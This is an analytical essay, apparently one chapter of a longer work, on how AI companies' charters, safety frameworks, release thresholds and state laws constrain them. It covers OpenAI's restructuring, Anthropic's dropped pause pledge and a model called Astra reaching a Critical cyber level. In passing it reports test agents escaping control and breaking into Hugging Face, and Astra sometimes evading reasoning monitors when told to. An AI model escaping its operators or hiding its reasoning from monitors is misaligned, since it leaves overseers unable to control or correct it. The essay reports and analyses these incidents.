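Outsiders could check the decision only in part. The partners could test the model, but until May they couldn't share what they found outside the programme. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, a problem the sceptics of 2019 would recognise. But Anthropic gave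 up sales while the restriction lasted, which is some evidence that it meant what it said.

### A warning without an algorithm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they didn't name an algorithm. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic says it was in "close consultation" with the US government on "what to disclose and when".

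The government had already issued warnings on 2 December that didn't quite agree. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the two companies then coordinated their statements to calm people down, after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

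The companies cited no policy that required this form of disclosure, and their existing policies suited it poorly. Anthropic's deadlines for software flaws are designed for cases where a maintainer can write a patch, which is impossible for a piece of mathematics. OpenAI's 2025 policy on software flaws, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, sets no deadline by default, so it allowed a long silence but did not require one. The two companies and the officials they consulted had to decide how much to say.

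The companies' decision not to name the weak algorithm is defensible. The remedy is to move to the newer standards whichever algorithm it is, so people can start without knowing the details. Naming it would show attackers where to look, and the history of Google's quantum result suggests that others might then find the weakness within months. The companies point out that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

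Silence still hurts defenders, because a hospital or bank that can't replace every system at once doesn't know which to replace first. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Attackers may also work out the secret by elimination. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a report that the findings do not break one widely used standard. That is reassuring, but each such report shortens the list of algorithms an attacker has to consider.

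Few people can check any of this. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). That is stronger support than the companies' word alone, but the public has to trust the agency. The joint statement contains no zero-knowledge proof like the one Google published in March, and no cryptographic fingerprint like those Anthropic posts for software flaws. A fingerprint would have let anyone confirm later what the companies knew in December. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long they waited.

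## What does an AI company's charter bind it to?

OpenAI and Anthropic had no policy that fitted their cryptographic discovery of December 2026, but each has founding documents that commit it to a public purpose. The best known is the OpenAI Charter of 2018, a page of principles on the company's website. It differs from a "charter" in company law, which usually means the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company and can limit what its directors may do.

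### A forecast and a promise

In the Charter, OpenAI committed to providing "public goods" that would help society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the time, it was publishing most of its research. It expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

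The sentence about publishing in OpenAI's charter is only a forecast. OpenAI didn't say which capability or kind of finding would lead it to publish less, or who would decide, and it set no limit on how much it could withhold. This makes the sentence almost impossible to break. If OpenAI published everything, its forecast would be wrong, but it would have broken no promise. It could also publish almost nothing, just to keep ideas from competitors, and the forecast would still look right.

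The invented laboratory could make a firmer commitment in one sentence by promising not to publish any method for finding flaws that vendors can't repair within a year, unless two named outsiders agree. People could still argue about whether a particular method qualified, but they would know what triggers the restriction and who can lift it.

OpenAI made a more definite promise about its competitors. It feared a race that would leave no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

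This stop-and-assist clause specifies an action and a rough threshold, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Under the clause, OpenAI also owes nothing to a rival that isn't ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that chief executive Sam Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Someone who shares that expectation has little reason to think the clause applies, however close the rivals are.

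When OpenAI made the promise in 2018, it was a small non-profit laboratory with little to lose by keeping it. Keeping it now could mean giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a severe case of what Kydland and Prescott called time inconsistency, so the promise means little unless somebody can hold OpenAI to it.

### How two states became involved

From 2019 to 2025, the OpenAI non-profit ran the business through a subsidiary. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, the mission and the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The non-profit's directors could therefore have cancelled a product or helped a rival, whatever it cost investors.

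OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was set to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. People still dispute the reasons for the dismissal, but the directors' legal power clearly wasn't enough without the support of staff and investors.

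In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have become a minority shareholder that funded work in areas such as health and education. The proposal didn't mention the Charter. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained before OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025.

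California and Delaware have different terms on the Charter. In its agreement with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles" the company will use. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to use those principles. Delaware's term is stronger, because a company can meet a duty to publish by leaving a web page online.

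*Not For Private Gain* quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it argues that the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, describes the Charter as still binding. The states could argue that OpenAI agreed with them to follow the Charter, but anyone else would find that argument hard to make.

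The certificate does contain another of the concessions. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they must be guided by the mission alone and ignore what shareholders stand to gain or lose. A director who approves a dangerous release for the money breaks this rule. The rule also gives directors who block such a release a good defence against investors who complain about lost profits.

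This rule aims to remove bias from the directors' judgement, but it doesn't make them cautious. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely support a risky release because more people would benefit sooner. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in 2024 OpenAI cut a longer mission statement to that one sentence, dropping its mention of safety. The non-profit's 2020 certificate, quoted by 80,000 Hours, mentions developing the technology safely, but only as something the organisation "may" support.

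The non-profit also has money at stake. It received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution.

### The power to stop a release

The non-profit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. The agreement with California requires the company to give the committee an effective right of approval by contract. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nothing in the agreement lets it waive a threshold, so it can be stricter than the framework but not more lenient.

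Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who doesn't sit on the company's board, chairs the committee. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and he said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance might mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

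These powers suit models better than research findings. The agreement mentions halting "models or AI systems", but not papers. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had a say in December's cryptographic announcement. The agreement also doesn't clearly let the committee force the company to disclose a danger. The closest thing to a disclosure minimum is a public report, at least once a year, on progress towards the mission.

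A power over releases also doesn't help when a model does harm before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on models that OpenAI was still testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. The committee's authority also covers development, but no public record shows whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes.

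Critics doubt that the committee could have done much with the information. It had four part-time members in November 2025, and ten months later Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the non-profit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The members also have close ties to the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September met a requirement for a second director who serves only the non-profit.

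The critics also complain about secrecy. OpenAI has not released the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers or the contract that gives it a right of approval. Not For Private Gain graded 20 commitments and found that OpenAI had clearly kept five and might have broken three. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because it had no evidence either way, so the grades mainly show how little an informed outsider can check. The writers had campaigned against the restructuring, but their grades don't look like a determined effort to find fault.

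OpenAI has responded by inviting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). The terms cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessments could make OpenAI considerably more open, but they do less about staffing, because the assessors aren't the committee's employees.

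### Did new principles replace the Charter?

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It didn't mention the Charter, the stop-and-assist clause or how much research the company would publish. But Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That is vaguer than the 2018 promise because it has no trigger, and it doesn't involve giving way to a rival. He also called the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited that worry with leading OpenAI to release its systems in steps.

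Commentators disagree about what this did to the Charter. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that the Charter was still on the website, including its clause on stepping aside.

OpenAI's pages support the second reading. In June 2026, two months after Altman's post, OpenAI still described the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI’s mission". But that same month, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, and listed Altman's. The company therefore has two sets of principles and hasn't explained which prevails if they conflict, despite Altman's promise to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

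OpenAI probably couldn't withdraw the Charter on its own, because its agreement with California ends only if both sides consent in writing. Rewording the Charter might be easier. The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to certain listed changes, including changes to the company's mission or control, but edits to the Charter are not among them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

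Anthropic relies more on who elects its directors than on a list of principles. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's directors must therefore consider profit when they decide about safety, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. An Anthropic director could weigh all three properly and still approve a risky release partly because it would make money.

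The main protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they couldn't force faster releases by voting.

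People inside the company have more power to change the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The agreement governing the trust was not public, and loops presumed it gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the structure protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors better than from the company's founders and staff, who could change their minds when a valuable model is ready.

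In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, which has an ordinary corporate structure, and concludes that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". That seems too sweeping, given the delays Kolter described and Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. But neither example proves that the company's structure was the reason, because managers may have wanted to wait anyway.

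### Who could make them comply?

A company may keep a promise because of its reputation, a contract, company law or the threat of action by public authorities.

| Source of force | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The Charter and the 2026 principles | Public statements about safety |
| Contract | The agreement with California, and the committee's right of approval | The trust agreement |
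| Company law | Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Directors balance the mission with profit, and the trust elects most of them |
| Public enforcement | Charity regulators and general law | General law |

Anyone can damage a company's reputation, but its staff and customers may care about something other than its charter. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their influence to bring back the chief executive after the board, which was legally responsible for the company's mission, had dismissed him.

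A contract binds a company more firmly than a charter does, but generally only the parties can enforce it. California can take a dispute over its agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court, but a researcher who relied on the Charter's commitment to public goods can't.

Under company law, shareholders with 2 per cent of the shares can sue if directors neglect a public benefit corporation's purpose. In OpenAI's case, that stake would have cost about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation. For listed companies, a stake worth $2 million is also enough under Delaware law, so many more investors have been able to bring such a suit against Anthropic since it listed on 19 November. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and critic of OpenAI's restructuring, told 80,000 Hours that a suit against the company now has a better chance because the safety mission is in its certificate. Even so, few investors would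 sue to make their company earn less. According to a reader's guide attached to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no Delaware public benefit corporation has been found liable for failing its mission.

Public authorities can sue an AI company without owning shares in it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI's non-profit and company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which would apply to OpenAI even if it had no charter. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control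 of agents during testing more than 80 times, after publicly disclosing 27 such incidents.

California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, so the orders would probably matter far more. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

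If California wins its claim that OpenAI misled people, public promises about safety will carry more legal weight, because breaking them could count as deception. But that would also give companies a reason to promise less. A court could check whether a company kept a promise to monitor every experiment, but it could hardly hold a company to a forecast that safety concerns will reduce publishing. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has already responded to this incentive. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework, narrower and weaker than its voluntary one, to comply with a California law that penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks.

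## What happened to AI release thresholds when models reached them?

The voluntary safety frameworks of OpenAI and its main rivals rely on release thresholds. A release threshold is a test result or capability level, named in advance, that triggers a specified restriction or safeguard. The invented laboratory could adopt a simple threshold that restricts its method to vetted defenders if the method finds serious flaws in at least three of ten unfamiliar products. Whoever writes such a policy has to name a capability, choose a test for it, specify the safeguard that follows, and settle who decides and how the policy can change.

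OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before anyone outside the company uses it. An internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, although a board committee can halt a release.

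Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend, and AI that can automate research. It has no threshold for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make most decisions, and the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the company's trust. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" that call for tighter security or limits on deployment.

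### What the thresholds leave open

Even when a threshold is numerical, someone has to interpret the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a warning score of 80 per cent. Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly and refused to answer many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The second method is safer because a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. Astra exceeded the warning score on two of four such tests by the first method and on three by the second, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards.

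Choosing a warning score is harder when no model has yet shown the ability being tested. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI replaced two tests with three new ones and set provisional warning scores, partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Astra didn't reach any of those scores. OpenAI says it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. But it announced the new tests and Astra's results together, so outsiders couldn't examine the thresholds first.

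In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, saying that such tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. It now defines each threshold by a capability and uses whatever evidence it has to argue whether a model has reached it. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. If more computing power and better algorithms normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic would still have to judge how much of the speed-up came from automation rather than from extra staff or computing power.

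Someone must also decide when a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't lead to catastrophe. Neither company names an acceptable probability. Anthropic used to list specific controls for each level of danger but now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future systems.

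The companies also allow for weaker safeguards if a rival is less careful. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI's safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's, but that would be easy if the rival had almost none. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

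### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in this field in its first policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

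Anthropic revised the policy eight times between then and July 2026, often replacing a specific requirement with a more flexible one. In October 2024 it extended the longest allowed gap between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin from its testing method. The original policy required stronger safeguards if a model became able to copy itself and survive without human help. The revision called for further testing instead, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first chose wasn't dangerous enough to need more.

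On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic argues that the main danger at that level is many people bypassing a model's safeguards, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That may well be right, but the timing gives outsiders a reason to doubt how firm the standard was.

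The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard on its own. Press reports that Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause were therefore correct.

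Anthropic still has a narrower commitment for models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every close competitor has good safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. But it has not committed to delay if a close competitor has poor safeguards, a situation it thinks is likely enough to prepare for, or if it can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

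Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The existence of careless rivals is not enough to support the argument. Suppose five developers each have a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent, and it falls to 7.8 per cent if one developer stops. A lone pause would therefore remove almost a fifth of the risk, unless it made the other four more dangerous. Anthropic believes that a pause would make them more dangerous. It may be right, but the effect is very hard to measure and the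 company has a commercial interest in believing it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and had said at most that they would revise it as they learned more.

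The 2024 version of the pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But that was an exception to a general rule, and in 2026 Anthropic removed the rule. Like OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival, the pledge had become much harder to keep since the company made it. The policy was also easy to change, since Anthropic needs only its board's approval and can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

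In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and show an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with other developers, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The company also promises not to weaken its protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

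### Astra reaches the Critical level

Critics saw a gap in OpenAI's framework from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. If a model reached that level, the company was to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

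On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. The largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI promised to revise the framework. It restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra went on general release two days later, 27 days after the first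 announcement.

The evidence on Astra's ability left some doubt. OpenAI's experts had it try to break into a well-protected browser without giving it any ideas. It produced a working attack in 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then adapted the attack to the standard version in another 12 hours. It also broke into a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

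Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so the company could have argued for the lower level. It chose Critical, even though that made the release harder to justify.

It is less clear that OpenAI obeyed its own rule. On a strict reading, the rule required OpenAI to halt all development of Astra, but the company let work that met the new controls continue. OpenAI could reply that the halt applied only until it had specified safeguards, and that it listed the first of them on 7 August. It could also reply that it didn't formally place Astra at the Critical level until September. Both replies are consistent with the rule's text, but they make the rule easy to satisfy, because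 OpenAI writes the standard, judges whether it has met it, and chooses when to announce that a model has crossed the threshold.

Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards just as it needed them. OpenAI had already begun rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it released Astra under the April 2025 framework. It had therefore published no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check whether the safeguards were sufficient.

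Still, the threshold affected OpenAI's decisions. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored. It also set tighter release terms than usual. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks such as writing demonstration attacks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Selected testers got those abilities first, as OpenAI had planned, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend access to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

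In tests designed to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made five attempts would have a 36 per cent chance of getting past the model at least once. The test requests were deliberately difficult, but a determined attacker would also choose difficult requests. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's other software, which screens conversations and blocks misuse.

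One of the layers was weaker than before. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI responded that Astra was much less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, the previous model attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The decision to release may have been reasonable, but it depended on how much weight OpenAI gave each of these results.

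### From company policy to legal duty

California, New York and the European Union have each turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

| Law | What large developers must do | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
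| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary. Developers can sign and follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, and those who don't sign have to show this in some other way.

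SB 53 lets a company choose most of the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and California can then penalise it for not following them. The law does much less to stop the company from weakening the framework, which it may do if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Do companies promise less when the promise is enforceable?

SB 53 could therefore create an incentive to promise less. Not For Private Gain sees that incentive behind OpenAI's second safety framework of May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI has designated this framework under SB 53, so it is the one that OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under that law.

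| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the highest hacking level | Halt development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No rule on halting development |
| Models covered | Released models and some still in development or internal use | Mainly released models |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it where it is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
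| Size of harm considered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework | Included, but without settled risk levels |

The two documents describe the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the voluntary one contains the rule about halting development. The critics are right that OpenAI also promises less about outside testing and unreleased models in the legal framework, which a regulator can enforce. Their claim that the legal framework is narrower is weaker, because it covers much smaller disasters and adds manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the voluntary framework in 2025.

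OpenAI replies that the legal framework was never meant to replace the voluntary one. When it published the legal framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's actions in August support this, since it delayed Astra and accepted large costs under a framework that SB 53 didn't require it to follow. If every voluntary promise automatically became enforceable, the company might not have published the rule on halting development.

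The timing also suggests that enforcement isn't the main reason for weaker promises. OpenAI wrote its clause on careless rivals, and left the Critical safeguards unspecified, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause eight weeks after that law took effect, which fits the critics' theory better. But Anthropic cited competition and too little regulation, and a law that bound all its competitors would have weakened both reasons. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments in separate documents.

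California's fines are probably too small to influence these choices much. A company that thought it had a 10 per cent chance of violating one promise would expect to pay at most $100,000 in fines for making it, far less than a few weeks' delay to a leading model would cost. Bad publicity and the burden of a lawsuit may matter more. The European fines could be much larger, since 3 per cent of a $30 billion turnover would be $900 million. But companies can't avoid that risk just by promising less, because the AI Act imposes duties of its own.

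OpenAI has even asked for more legislation. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on what state laws have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this approach "reverse federalism" and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill among the templates for it. This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't fear enforcement, but a company gives up little by supporting such laws when they mostly let it write its own promises.

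If OpenAI had ignored its rule on halting development in August, California probably couldn't have penalised it under SB 53, because the rule isn't in the framework OpenAI designated under that law. California could close this gap by making every published safety policy enforceable, but that would give companies a stronger reason to publish less. The law could instead require a minimum response to the most dangerous capabilities. Companies couldn't avoid that requirement by promising less, but legislators would have to define the thresholds themselves, which OpenAI and Anthropic have found difficult even with full access to their own models.

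## How can an advance rule allow for what its authors did not foresee?

OpenAI wrote its rule on Critical capabilities in April 2025. Sixteen months later, when a model had already come close to the threshold, the company had to work out what the rule required. Anyone who writes release rules in advance will eventually get a result that the rules don't fit. Following a fixed rule may then lead to a bad decision, while allowing free judgement returns the decision to people who have something to publish. One of several designs between these two is a ceiling on what the author may release, but whoever sets it needs a rough idea of which findings to expect.

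### Charging for exceptions

An escape clause needs a penalty for using it, because a rule that people can set aside without consequence doesn't bind them. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann showed how this works for central banks. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can dismiss the banker, but suffers a loss if it does. In ordinary times the loss outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the promise of low inflation is credible. In a severe crisis the benefit would outweigh the loss, and a banker who knows this gives in to the government to avoid being dismissed.

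The invented laboratory could apply the same logic to its 90-day deadline for software flaws. In the earlier example, publishing an unrepaired flaw did 10 units of harm and waiting until day 180 did 5, so waiting prevented 5. If the laboratory would lose 8 units by breaking its deadline, it will publish, and a vendor that expects this has a reason to hurry. If publication would instead do 50 units of harm, waiting would prevent 45, so the laboratory will accept the loss of 8 and wait. Any loss between 5 and 45 would lead the laboratory to publish in the first case and wait in the second.

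Unfortunately, the vendor with the worse flaw can make the same calculation and count on an extension, so the clause weakens the deadline for the flaws that most need repairing. The laboratory could restore some of the pressure by warning the vendor's customers, without giving details, whenever it grants extra time.

In later work, Lohmann argues that overriding an institution has consequences for those who do it only if an audience notices and punishes them, and that sometimes "nobody cares enough to make a fuss". This is the main reason to require a public explanation, which has this effect only if people read it. Project Zero publishes a count of its extensions, so each new one is easy to see.

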